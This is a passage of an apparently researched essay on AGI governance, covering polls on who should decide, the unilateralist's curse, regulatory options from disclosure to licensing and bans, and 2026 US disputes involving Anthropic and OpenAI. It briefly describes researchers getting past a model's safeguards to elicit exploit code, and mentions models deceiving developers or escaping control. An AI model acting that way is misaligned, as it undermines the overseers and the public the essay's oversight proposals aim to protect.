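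The second condition changes who has to organise. Today, people who oppose superintelligence must persuade a government to stop a handful of rich companies. Under the Statement, the companies would have to persuade the public. A few companies can organise far more easily than billions of people, so it seems reasonable to put the burden on the companies.

However, the Statement does not define "strong public buy-in". It could mean 51% of Americans in an opinion poll, which would leave out most of the people at risk, or two-thirds of voters in every country, which might never happen. It therefore matters a great deal who would choose the definition.

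Critics also doubt that the public is a good judge of technologies it has never seen. Many people objected to in vitro fertilisation (IVF) before the first baby conceived that way was born in 1978, and most came to accept it afterwards. If doctors had needed strong public buy-in first, millions of people might not exist. But unlike couples who tried IVF, anyone who tries superintelligence exposes everyone else to it.

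Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* objects more bluntly that such a ban is a futile and perhaps dangerous attempt to halt technological progress. If someone would build superintelligence regardless, a ban would mainly stop people who obey the law. Even if it were correct, this argument about enforcement would not remove the public's right to refuse.

### Polls on AGI and on who should decide

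Polls suggest that the American public has not given its permission. NORC at the University of Chicago interviewed 2,140 American adults for the Associated Press in late September 2026. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. About eight in ten told the same pollsters that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. These answers support a slower pace, but the respondents were not choosing whether to build AGI at all.

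A poll a year earlier came closer to that question. Between September 29 and October 5, 2025, the firm Bryson Gillette asked 2,000 American adults how companies should develop "superhuman AI", which it described as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% thought nobody should develop it until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody ever should. Only 5% wanted it developed as quickly as possible.

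The Future of Life Institute published these results three days before it launched the Statement, so it had an interest in the answers. Respondents also read that many researchers expected a jump from expert-level to superhuman AI "within months or even weeks", though the description mentioned enormous possible benefits too. The answers were not very consistent either. Although 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause, regulating AI like ordinary software was among the three most popular approaches. Many respondents evidently favored almost any approach that sounded like oversight. The poll is good evidence that Americans reject a race, but weaker evidence that they have settled on a ban.

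In *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), Bryson Gillette also asked respondents who should determine "whether and how to develop advanced AI". International scientific organisations came first, national regulatory agencies a close second, and independent scientific organisations third. Technology companies came fourth overall, but first among the respondents who knew least about what AI can already do.

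Fox News got a different answer in December 2025 from 1,001 registered voters. In *Voters say go slow on AI development*, Balara (2025) reported that 28% wanted the technology industry to oversee AI, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. Industry was the most popular single choice, but the three government options totalled 61%. Fox did not offer scientific organisations as an option, which may explain much of the contrast. It also asked about overseeing AI in general, not about whether to build AGI.

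Americans want more from their government on AI than they expect to get. *AI Topline* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) reports that 65% of 1,330 adults surveyed in February and March 2026 said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, while 26% said "about the right amount" and 8% said "too much". But in the September poll that Labow describes, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, a larger share than trusted either party. Most people also doubted that government policy would ensure AI was used appropriately (CBS News, *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*).

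That distrust partly follows party politics. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI. Some Democrats may be judging the current Republican president more than government as an institution.

All these samples are American, and Americans are about 4% of the people at risk. The scientific bodies that came first in the Bryson Gillette poll have no power to stop a company, so they could make the decision only if a government agreed to enforce it.

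### The unilateralist's curse

Leaving the decision to each developer would be dangerous even if all of them were careful and well-meaning. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explained why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), using an imagined group of scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of the group think the discovery is too dangerous to publish, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and it soon becomes widely known.

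Suppose that building AGI now would be a mistake, and that each of five developers has an independent 10% chance of misjudging this and going ahead. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9^5, or about 59%. The chance that at least one goes ahead is therefore

1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41%.

The developer that goes ahead will usually be the one that most underestimates the danger, so the caution of the others does not help. If the developers had to act by majority vote, their separate errors would tend to cancel out:

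| Number of developers | Chance of a mistaken launch if any one can act alone | Chance if a majority must agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.9% |
| 9 | 61% | 0.09% |

Real developers do not judge independently. They read the same research and hire one another's staff, so they may all make the same mistake. If their errors matched perfectly, the chance of a mistaken launch would be 10% under either rule. Competition raises the chance, because a developer that expects a rival to launch has more reason to launch too. The 41% figure is an illustration, but the risk grows with each additional developer.

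Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position defer to the group, for example by following a majority. Developers could try this without government. But the most optimistic developer would have to give up a project it believed in, and nothing would stop it from leaving the agreement.

The same arithmetic counts against vetoes. Suppose AGI would be good for the world and five governments each have a veto. If each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly using it, the chance that at least one blocks AGI is again 41%. This is a reason to prefer majority decisions to rules that let any single participant start or stop the project.

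### What governments can do that companies cannot

A government can compel companies to obey. An agreement among five developers does not bind a sixth, but a country's law binds every company under its jurisdiction, including those founded after the law passed.

Governments can also act on secret information. An intelligence agency may know how far a foreign project has advanced, or how well a model can help someone design a weapon, and be unable to publish either fact. Officials can weigh such evidence when deciding whether a training run should go ahead, but voters cannot check a decision if they are not allowed to see the reasons for it.

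Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, and a pact to delay a new model could look like such an agreement. When Amodei complains that some useful coordination is legally difficult, he is therefore partly asking for permission that only a government can give. Anthropic could also promise to slow down if Chinese developers did, but it could not negotiate an inspection regime with China, because only states can sign treaties.

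These powers enable governments to make decisions about AGI, but legitimacy is the right to decide for others, which is different from the ability to decide well. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) notes that, from a democratic standpoint, it may matter a great deal which body makes the rules and where its authority comes from. An elected government gets its authority from citizens, who chose it and can remove it, while a developer's directors have no comparable claim to decide for the public. Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, observes that OpenAI and Anthropic now shape the public's idea of the future much as states do, but without any formal democratic accountability.

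### The case against governments

Officials know much less about frontier models than the people who build them, and often depend on developers for information. They could therefore ban something harmless or approve something deadly. Governments can reduce this gap by hiring experts and requiring disclosure, as drug regulators do even though they don't develop drugs. The gap also matters less for deciding how much risk the public should accept. An engineer may be the best judge of whether a model has a 1% or a 5% chance of escaping control, but has no special knowledge of whether either chance is acceptable.

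Governments are also slow. A legislature can take years to pass a law, and several generations of models may appear in that time. The harm this does depends on the rules in the meantime: a slow government lets companies run the risk if they may proceed until a law stops them, and delays the benefits if they need permission first. If a safe AGI could prevent even a tenth of all deaths, a needless delay of one year would mean about six million preventable deaths, so people who favour public permission should not treat slowness as harmless.

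Industry can capture a regulator, meaning that officials come to serve the companies they oversee. AI developers have money for lobbying and well-paid jobs to offer former officials. A captured regulator could be worse than none, because it would give the companies' decisions official approval and might write rules that keep out new competitors.

Even an honest government may represent its people badly. American voters choose between two main parties that differ on taxes, abortion, immigration and much else, so a vote for either reveals little about the voter's view of AGI. Much of the world's population lives under governments that do not hold free elections. A government with authority over AGI could also use that authority for its own purposes, for instance to punish a company that had offended the president.

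Foreigners may have the most reason to distrust a government's decisions about AGI. Warren points out that a decision made democratically in one country can be experienced as tyranny in another. American officials answer to American voters, who might accept a risk to the whole world to gain an advantage over China. A government might also use AGI to dominate other countries, whereas a private developer at least wants customers there.

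This is the best argument for keeping governments out, but it does not make companies better representatives. Koenig-Archibugi suggests using the all-affected principle to compare imperfect arrangements by how far each falls short of it. About 4% of the world's people have some influence over a decision by the US government. Influence over a decision by Anthropic's board is limited to the trustees, who elect most of the directors, and the shareholders, chiefly the co-founders, who elect the rest. The government does better by this measure, though it still leaves out nearly everyone. But the measure doesn't account for what each body might do with its power, and a foreigner could reasonably fear the US government more than Anthropic.

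### Citizens' assemblies and referendums

A citizens' assembly brings together ordinary people, chosen by lottery, to hear evidence and make recommendations. Its members don't have to raise campaign money or run for re-election. It can also include people from other countries. If organisers drew 1,000 people at random from the whole world, they could expect about 177 Indians, 41 Americans, two or three Malawians and one Azerbaijani. A dictator could not choose the members from his own country, though he could still put pressure on them.

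In 2021, a Global Assembly of 100 people met to discuss climate change, but governments had no duty to follow its advice. Assemblies have had more effect when a parliament wanted their help. Ireland set one up in 2016 with 99 citizens, who recommended replacing the constitutional ban on abortion, and about two-thirds of voters approved a change in a 2018 referendum.

An assembly on AGI would face some difficulties that Ireland's did not. Its members would depend on experts who disagree enormously about the risk, so whoever picked the experts could strongly influence the verdict. The members would probably not see classified evidence. And billions of people who were not drawn in the lottery could fairly ask why 1,000 strangers had the right to accept a risk of death on their behalf.

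A referendum gives every eligible voter in a country a say. In 1978 Austrians voted on whether to start up a completed nuclear power station at Zwentendorf. A majority of 50.5% voted against it, and the plant never opened. A public can therefore refuse an expensive technology even after the money has been spent. A reactor without fuel can stand idle safely, but a developer might already be using a finished model internally, or a thief might have copied it, so a vote on AGI would need to come before the training run.

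A yes-or-no question also suits a reactor better than AGI, because people may want AGI built more slowly, or only if other countries accept the same limits. Voters could not vote on every new model. They could vote once on general limits and leave an agency to apply them, but the agency would then make many of the important decisions. The Austrian vote also excluded people across the border whom an accident could have harmed, and a national vote on AGI would exclude far more.

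Neither method works without government support. The Irish parliament had to put the question to the voters, and Austria's parliament passed a law against nuclear power after the vote there. A world assembly could show what informed people from many countries want, but a developer could ignore its decision unless a state was willing to enforce it.

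## How much power a government could have over a developer

To enforce a public decision about AGI, a government needs legal power over the companies that build it. A weak law only requires developers to publish their safety plans, while the strongest would make it a crime to build the most advanced models. Between these, the largest increase in power is from inspecting and advising to holding a veto, the legal authority to stop a training run or a release.

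An imaginary case shows how much these powers differ. A developer plans to start selling a new model in a week, and its staff have already used the model for a month. A test then shows that the model can guide someone with no training in biology through most of the steps of making a dangerous virus. Engineers add a filter that stops most such requests, and the executives decide that this is good enough.

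| Power | What triggers it | Deadline | Who decides on the release | How the developer can object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | A new model | Release day | Developer | Contest any fine in court |
| Incident reports | A theft, a failed safeguard or a loss of control | 1 to 15 days | Developer | Contest any fine in court |
| Embedded evaluators | Nothing, because access is continuous | Days or weeks to report a new danger | Developer | Reply to the findings |
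| Testing without a veto | A planned release | A date set by law | Developer | Publish a reply |
| Power to block | An unacceptable risk | Depends on the law | Agency or court | Appeal to a court |
| Licensing | A plan to train a model | None, since no permit means no training | Agency | Appeal against a refusal |
| Prohibition | Any attempt to build the model | None | Legislature | Ask legislators to change the law |

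### Publishing plans and reporting incidents

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. It covers models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. A developer of such a model with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. By release day, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments for the model. The developer in the example would have to disclose the virus problem by Monday, but could then start selling.

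SB 53 also requires a large developer to follow its own framework. If the framework ruled out releasing a model that gave beginners this much help, the release would break the law, and California's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million. A developer whose framework allowed the release would not break the law. The law therefore gives developers a reason to make vague promises instead of strict ones.

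Developers must also report critical safety incidents to California's emergency services office within 15 days. The state's definition mostly covers cases where someone has suffered harm or a model has deceived its developer outside a test, so the virus result would probably not count. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows only 72 hours for such reports. The legislature first voted to forbid releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the version Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign dropped that rule. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law, cites both states' laws and Illinois's SB 315 as evidence of a consensus and urges Congress to adopt their common requirements nationwide.

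A Republican and a Democrat in the House have drafted a national law along these lines. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) would count any failure of a model's safeguards as an incident, so a leaky filter might qualify. The developer would have 15 days to report it to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models. In the example, the report would be due eight days after sales began.

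A developer that broke these rules would face a fine of up to $1 million a day. A company with sales of $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day, so the fine alone would hardly deter it. Anthropic would instead tie penalties to a company's worldwide revenue and raise them for repeated violations, according to Quartz (2026).

### Evaluators inside the company

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes five principles for federal law: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace for the whole industry. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who has ongoing access to a developer, similar to an employee's. In the example, the evaluator could learn of the virus result on the day of the test instead of waiting for the company's report.

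The evaluator's legal position determines what happens next. Under the Great American AI Act, every large developer would have to hire a CAISI-licensed auditor at least twice a year and give it access to staff, systems and unredacted records. If the auditor found that a model's risks were no longer acceptable, it would have seven days to tell CAISI, and the developer would then have seven more to respond. If the auditor reached that conclusion on the day of the test, its report would be due on release day and the developer's response a week later. The developer would have until three weeks after the release to describe what it had done.

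An attorney general could ask a court to make a developer comply with the Act. But the main parts of the draft Act don't prohibit releasing a dangerous model, so a judge could probably stop the release only if it violated the developer's own framework.

The draft's test for acceptable risk is also questionable. A developer has done enough if the "anticipated benefits of a frontier model outweigh its level of catastrophic risk". Because this lets gains to some people cancel a danger to others, an auditor could approve the virus-making model if its expected medical benefits were large enough, even if the people in danger would never receive them. The test also leaves a private auditor to decide how much risk the public should accept, which is a political question.

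Amodei has compared outside evaluators to the officials who supervise banks. The political scientist David Karpf rejects the comparison in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), arguing that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties on banks that ignore them. That is a good objection to voluntary evaluators, who depend on the company's goodwill.

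Even real penalties help only if officials use them. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that the supervisors had seen the problems but had not forced the bank to fix them in time.

### Tests that cannot stop a release

Under OpenAI's blueprint, the most capable models would have to go through a CAISI evaluation before release, once CAISI had the staff and equipment for it. CAISI could recommend changes but could not approve or block the release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed its legal deadline because it lacked people or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

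In the example, CAISI might discover the virus problem itself and recommend a delay. The developer could then publish the warning beside its own reply and start selling the model on Monday. The warning might still frighten away customers, and it would be damaging evidence in court if someone later used the model to make a virus. But a company that expected a rival to overtake it might accept those risks.

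American drug law once had a deadline of this kind. Under a 1938 act, a manufacturer could sell a new drug after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In 1960 a manufacturer applied to sell thalidomide, which later turned out to cause severe birth defects. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly declared the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. Congress abolished automatic approval in 1962. Kelsey could keep delaying approval because the FDA had the power to refuse the drug, whereas under OpenAI's blueprint CAISI could neither refuse a model nor extend the deadline.

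The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) adds that most of what the blueprint relies on, including its thresholds and qualified assessors, does not exist yet. The deadline makes this a serious weakness, because opponents could defeat testing by cutting CAISI's budget. But OpenAI has a fair reason for the deadline, since a new, understaffed agency could otherwise delay a useful and harmless model for months.

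A Senate bill, S. 2938, would put the Department of Energy in charge of testing AI systems. Developers would have to take part and hand over information on request, and those that broke the rules would be fined at least $1 million a day, according to Congress Docket, a website that summarises bills.

### Power to block

Amodei's plan would let the government block a model's release, training or internal use if the model posed an unacceptable risk to the public. In the example, officials could stop Monday's sale. If the test had found that the model might escape its developer's control, stopping the sale would have come a month too late, because staff were already using the model. Authority over training and internal use would let officials act earlier.

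Amodei wants a "well-defined administrative process" so that officials cannot make arbitrary or secret decisions. Congress would still have to decide how much risk is unacceptable, how long officials may take and how a company can appeal. It could follow the rules for drug trials, under which a company that wants to test a new drug on people sends its plans to the FDA and may begin after 30 days unless the FDA puts the trial on hold. A similar rule for AI would let developers release harmless models on time. It would also let officials stop the sale in the example and give their reasons, and the developer could then challenge the decision in court.

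These decisions would be hard under any procedure. Officials would have to judge whether a filter that stops most dangerous requests is good enough, and no accepted standard exists. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, thinks disputed judgement calls are unavoidable because the science of risk assessment is so immature. Lifland still supports the power because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

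A judge could make the decision instead of an agency. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would have the government go to court to halt development, internal use or release if other safeguards failed. Requiring a judge's approval would make it harder for a president to punish a company for political reasons. But government lawyers would have less than a week to persuade a judge who might know nothing about AI or virology. Courts can issue temporary orders within days, but a cautious judge might refuse to stop a large company's product on the evidence of one test.

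The European Union already has a limited power of this kind. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents about a general-purpose model and evaluate the model. If it has serious concerns, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. Developers' duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the developer can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice.

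The developer in the example would not need the Commission's approval before Monday, so the Commission would probably act after the release. It could then take the model off the European market, but people elsewhere could keep using it, and a virus made with its help could still reach Europe.

### A waiting period for self-improvement

Amodei also proposes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and an agency could lengthen the wait substantially. This would give evaluators time to find further problems before the company used the model to help build its successor, but it would not stop the sale in the example.

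Lifland's group estimated the effect by assuming that the rule began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model. In its median forecast, the wait postponed the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These estimates are very uncertain, and the delay could be shorter if developers improved their models in steps too small to count as significant. Lifland thinks many years of slower progress are necessary and would rather limit the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Computing power is also easier to measure than capability.

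### Permits and prohibition

An agency with the power to block a company must find a reason to stop it, while under a licensing system the company must persuade the agency before it begins. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that combined licensing with a ban. According to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a process for reviewing models.

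Developers would then need permits from this Department of Artificial Intelligence and would have to give it complete access to their data centres and computer systems. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the head of the department could also decide which models count as advanced and change the threshold as the technology improves. By contrast, the Energy Department could change the threshold in its testing bill only if Congress agreed (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). That rule would give elected legislators more control, but they might take years to update a threshold that becomes obsolete in months.

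In the example, the department would have monitored the model since before training began. It would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so the developer probably could not sell on Monday without the department's approval. A company that evaded the rules could be dissolved, and individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years.

The same bill would prohibit superintelligence, but it defines the term much more broadly than usual, to include any system that can match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. That describes AGI, and arguably some models already on sale in 2026. The department would have to supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, so a strict reading could require companies to destroy products that millions of people use. A narrower definition would avoid this, but regulators would then need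 a way to recognise a model that far exceeds human ability before it is finished.

Under a ban, nobody has to judge whether a particular filter is good enough, but all the benefits are lost, including any cures. Licensing is more flexible, but the agency that issues the permits would be deciding about AGI on everyone's behalf.

### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture is a particular worry because both leading developers have published detailed plans for the laws that would govern them. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has led to accusations of capture.

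OpenAI's blueprint leaves every release decision with the developer, which is what a company that wanted a weak regulator would propose. Amodei's plan would let officials stop Anthropic's own models, and a company that only wants light regulation rarely asks for that. Anthropic could still benefit if the rules cost smaller rivals more, but the public can adopt a good rule even when the company that proposed it had selfish reasons.

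The history of nuclear power shows how regulatory capture happens. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress split it in two in the 1970s. The Great American AI Act would repeat the original arrangement by requiring CAISI both to measure national security risks and to "accelerate the secure innovation and adoption" of AI. The draft also forbids governments to regulate an activity using information about it that a company shares with CAISI under CAISI's general duties.

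Splitting the agency only partly solved the problem. In late 2001, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission considered ordering the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio to shut down for an inspection by the end of the year, but let it run until February. Workers then found that acid had eaten into the reactor's lid, leaving less than a centimetre of steel. The commission's inspector general concluded that concern about the owner's costs had influenced the delay. Still, even an imperfect regulator sometimes uses its power to shut down a plant, which an agency without that power cannot do. In 1987 the commission shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators slept on duty.

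Congress could reduce the danger by choosing who does the testing. Under the Great American AI Act, a developer would hire its own auditor, and an auditor that wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient. Anthropic instead wants evaluators to be rated and assigned to companies, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

### Newcomers, speed and expertise

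Heavy regulation can protect established companies. NuScale, an American company that designs small nuclear reactors, spent about $500 million on its application for a design certificate and waited roughly six years for the result. Few start-ups could do that. But a rule that applies only to training runs above 10^26 operations affects companies that can already afford enormous computing bills, and an audit is a minor expense for them.

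Revenue thresholds meant to protect small companies can also exempt developers of dangerous models. Under the Great American AI Act, a company counts as a frontier developer only if it and its affiliates had more than $50 million in revenue the year before. A start-up that had raised billions of dollars but sold nothing would have none of these duties, however dangerous the model it trained. A threshold based on computing power alone would cover it.

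A regulator with a veto can cause harmful delays, but it can also work quickly. Pfizer applied for emergency authorisation of its Covid-19 vaccine on November 20, 2020, and the FDA granted it three weeks later. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees so that the FDA can hire more reviewers, and it now aims to decide on most new drugs within a year. When it misses that target, the drug stays off the market. But an agency that depends on companies' money may become too eager to please them.

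Critics also fear that domestic rules would slow American developers and cause them to fall behind Chinese ones. Amodei proposes combining such rules with export controls on advanced chips. This protects an American lead for a while, but Lifland argues the lead is too short for the slowdown that safety requires.

Weak government expertise may be the hardest problem to fix. The Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, roughly a ninth of what the Nuclear Regulatory Commission spends. Anthropic's contractual commitments for the coming year average about $100 million every half day. CAISI could pay its experts as much as the US vice president earns, but many could earn far more at a developer. The section establishing CAISI would also expire after three years.

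Drug regulators manage with less expertise than the industry because they place the burden of proof on the company. Manufacturers run most clinical trials and must convince the FDA's reviewers that the drug works and is safe enough. An AI regulator could require the developer in the example to prove that its filter works, and block the release if the proof were poor. This is another reason to prefer a power to block, since an agency that can only advise cannot insist on better evidence.

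### What the next Congress could pass

Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had passed committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September 2026. Sponsors must reintroduce any unfinished bills in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress.

Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to overcome a filibuster, and then the president's signature. If the president vetoes a bill, two-thirds of each house must vote to override the veto, which means 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. The public policy scholar Steven Cohen told Newsweek that the Trump administration would veto any AI regulation. Shobita Parthasarathy, another public policy scholar, thought Republicans might now be willing to work with Democrats because they had seen the consequences of doing nothing. Both interviews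 appear in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026).

The bill most likely to pass is something like the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced in July 2026 with co-sponsors including Trahan. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes a system of transparency reports, incident reports and independent audits, with more duties for larger developers. Provisions for embedded evaluators might also pass because, according to Amodei, the White House accord of September 2026 already supports something similar.

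The main obstacle to such a bill is preemption, in which federal law replaces state law. The Great American AI Act would bar states for three years from regulating AI model development. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours and that labour unions and consumer advocates also opposed it. OpenAI wants federal law to replace state laws on the same risks, while Amodei wants it to set a minimum that states may exceed in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, would accept preemption only for the specific duties that federal law already covers. That looks like the most plausible compromise, since Democrats have little reason to give up California's law for a federal one that is no stronger.

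Democrats could attach AI rules to a bill that Trump would find hard to veto, such as the annual defence bill. He vetoed it in December 2020, but Congress overrode him. A president can also act without Congress, as Trump did with an executive order on frontier AI in June 2026, but a successor can revoke such an order.

A general power to block models is unlikely to become law before Trump's term ends in January 2029, and a licensing system or a ban is even less likely. Wilkins reports that even moderate Democrats may not support the Sanders and Casar bill. A disaster could change this. Congress passed the 1938 drug law after a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 Americans, and strengthened it after thalidomide. But waiting for a disaster is a poor way to regulate this technology, because the first disaster might leave no legislature to respond. Without a disaster, the developer in the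 example would probably have to publish its test results and let auditors in, but could still start selling on Monday.

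## The US government's control of model releases in 2026

Congress has not given the US government a general power to block AI models, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department used an export law to force two off the market. Later that month, OpenAI limited the launch of a new model at the government's request. These decisions would count as collective if any government involvement were enough to make a decision about AI collective. They are a useful test of that idea because the president's officials acted with almost no involvement from Congress, the courts or the public.

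### A voluntary review, then an export ban

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order Trump issued on June 2, told officials to design a voluntary review of powerful new AI models. A developer could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. An earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days, according to Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were powerful enough for the review, based on classified tests of their hacking ability.

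The order's section on this review does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for AI models, and the order as a whole gives nobody a right they can enforce in court. The tests measure only hacking ability, so a model would not be covered merely because it could help someone make a biological virus or might escape its developer's control.

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It also gave a few trusted organisations Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest shareholders, then found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers' prompts led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

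Officials consulted the NSA about the findings and urged Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, according to The Executive Brief's *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic’s Fable 5*, a summary of press reports. Amodei asked for more time and information but did not commit to withdrawing it.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national, including the company's own employees, could use either model anywhere in the world. Gizmodo reported that Anthropic had less than ninety minutes to comply. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern, and argued that a narrow weakness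 was no reason to recall a model available to hundreds of millions of people.

The Commerce Department relaxed the controls in stages. On June 26 it let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic meanwhile trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often. The department lifted the controls on June 30, and the public could use Fable again on July 1, after 19 days without it. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models, along with staff and computing power to help test them.

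### OpenAI's delay and an unpublished framework

OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6 while Fable was still offline. On June 26 it announced that, at the government's request, it would first release the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad release. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes all three statements.

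On August 4, officials presented the voluntary review at the White House to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other large companies, which agreed to it. The administration did not publish it, but *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes its contents, based on reports and a source familiar with the briefing. The review reportedly covers models that are closed (kept on the developer's own servers), state of the art and a risk to national security, but the source said that officials had not clearly defined the last two terms. The review would last up to 30 days, during which the developer would hold the model in a high-security environment and limit its own employees' access.

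That last condition could matter more than the rest because it affects how a company uses a new model internally, which most proposals neglect. A 30-day pause would stop a developer from using the model to help build its successor during that time. But a company that submits a model only when it is nearly ready to launch, as officials reportedly asked, may already have used it internally for months.

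The framework was still secret on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it, including which models it covers and who may read it.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

When the government imposed the export controls, Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War. The military had used Claude since 2024. In the autumn of 2025 the department told Anthropic to accept a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

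The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts of the dispute. At a meeting on February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers, who "would never hold any veto power" over it. He gave the company three days to accept the department's terms. If it refused, the department would declare it a "supply chain risk", or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei replied that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. On February 27, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even if unrelated to the military.

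The government has a serious democratic argument against letting suppliers restrict how the military uses their AI. Voters choose a president to command the armed forces, and Congress writes the laws that limit what those forces may do. A supplier that adds its own limits is making policy on war and surveillance, and voters cannot remove its executives. If existing law permits too much surveillance, Congress can change it. Fox News reported in *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* that Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, argued that the president and the department should control military operations, "not a tech company".

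Anthropic answered that it had not tried to control the military. It had declined to sell its product for two purposes, and it repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another supplier. Its objection to autonomous weapons was partly technical, because it did not think Claude was reliable enough. Its objection to surveillance was more political, because Amodei thought AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

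Companies have refused governments on such grounds before. In 2016 the drug company Pfizer restricted sales of its drugs to stop American states from using them in executions. Elected legislatures had made capital punishment lawful, but few people would conclude that Pfizer had to supply the drugs. The states could look for another supplier or another method. A refusal resembles a veto only when the government has no alternative, and Hegseth had said the department had plenty of choices. The Defense Production Act, which lets a president require companies to put national defence orders first, exists partly for cases where the government has no alternative.

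A company may normally refuse an elected government's terms, and the government may then buy from another company. It is harder to decide whether the government may also punish the company for refusing. Anthropic had to sue in two courts because officials had relied on two procurement laws, and the courts disagreed.

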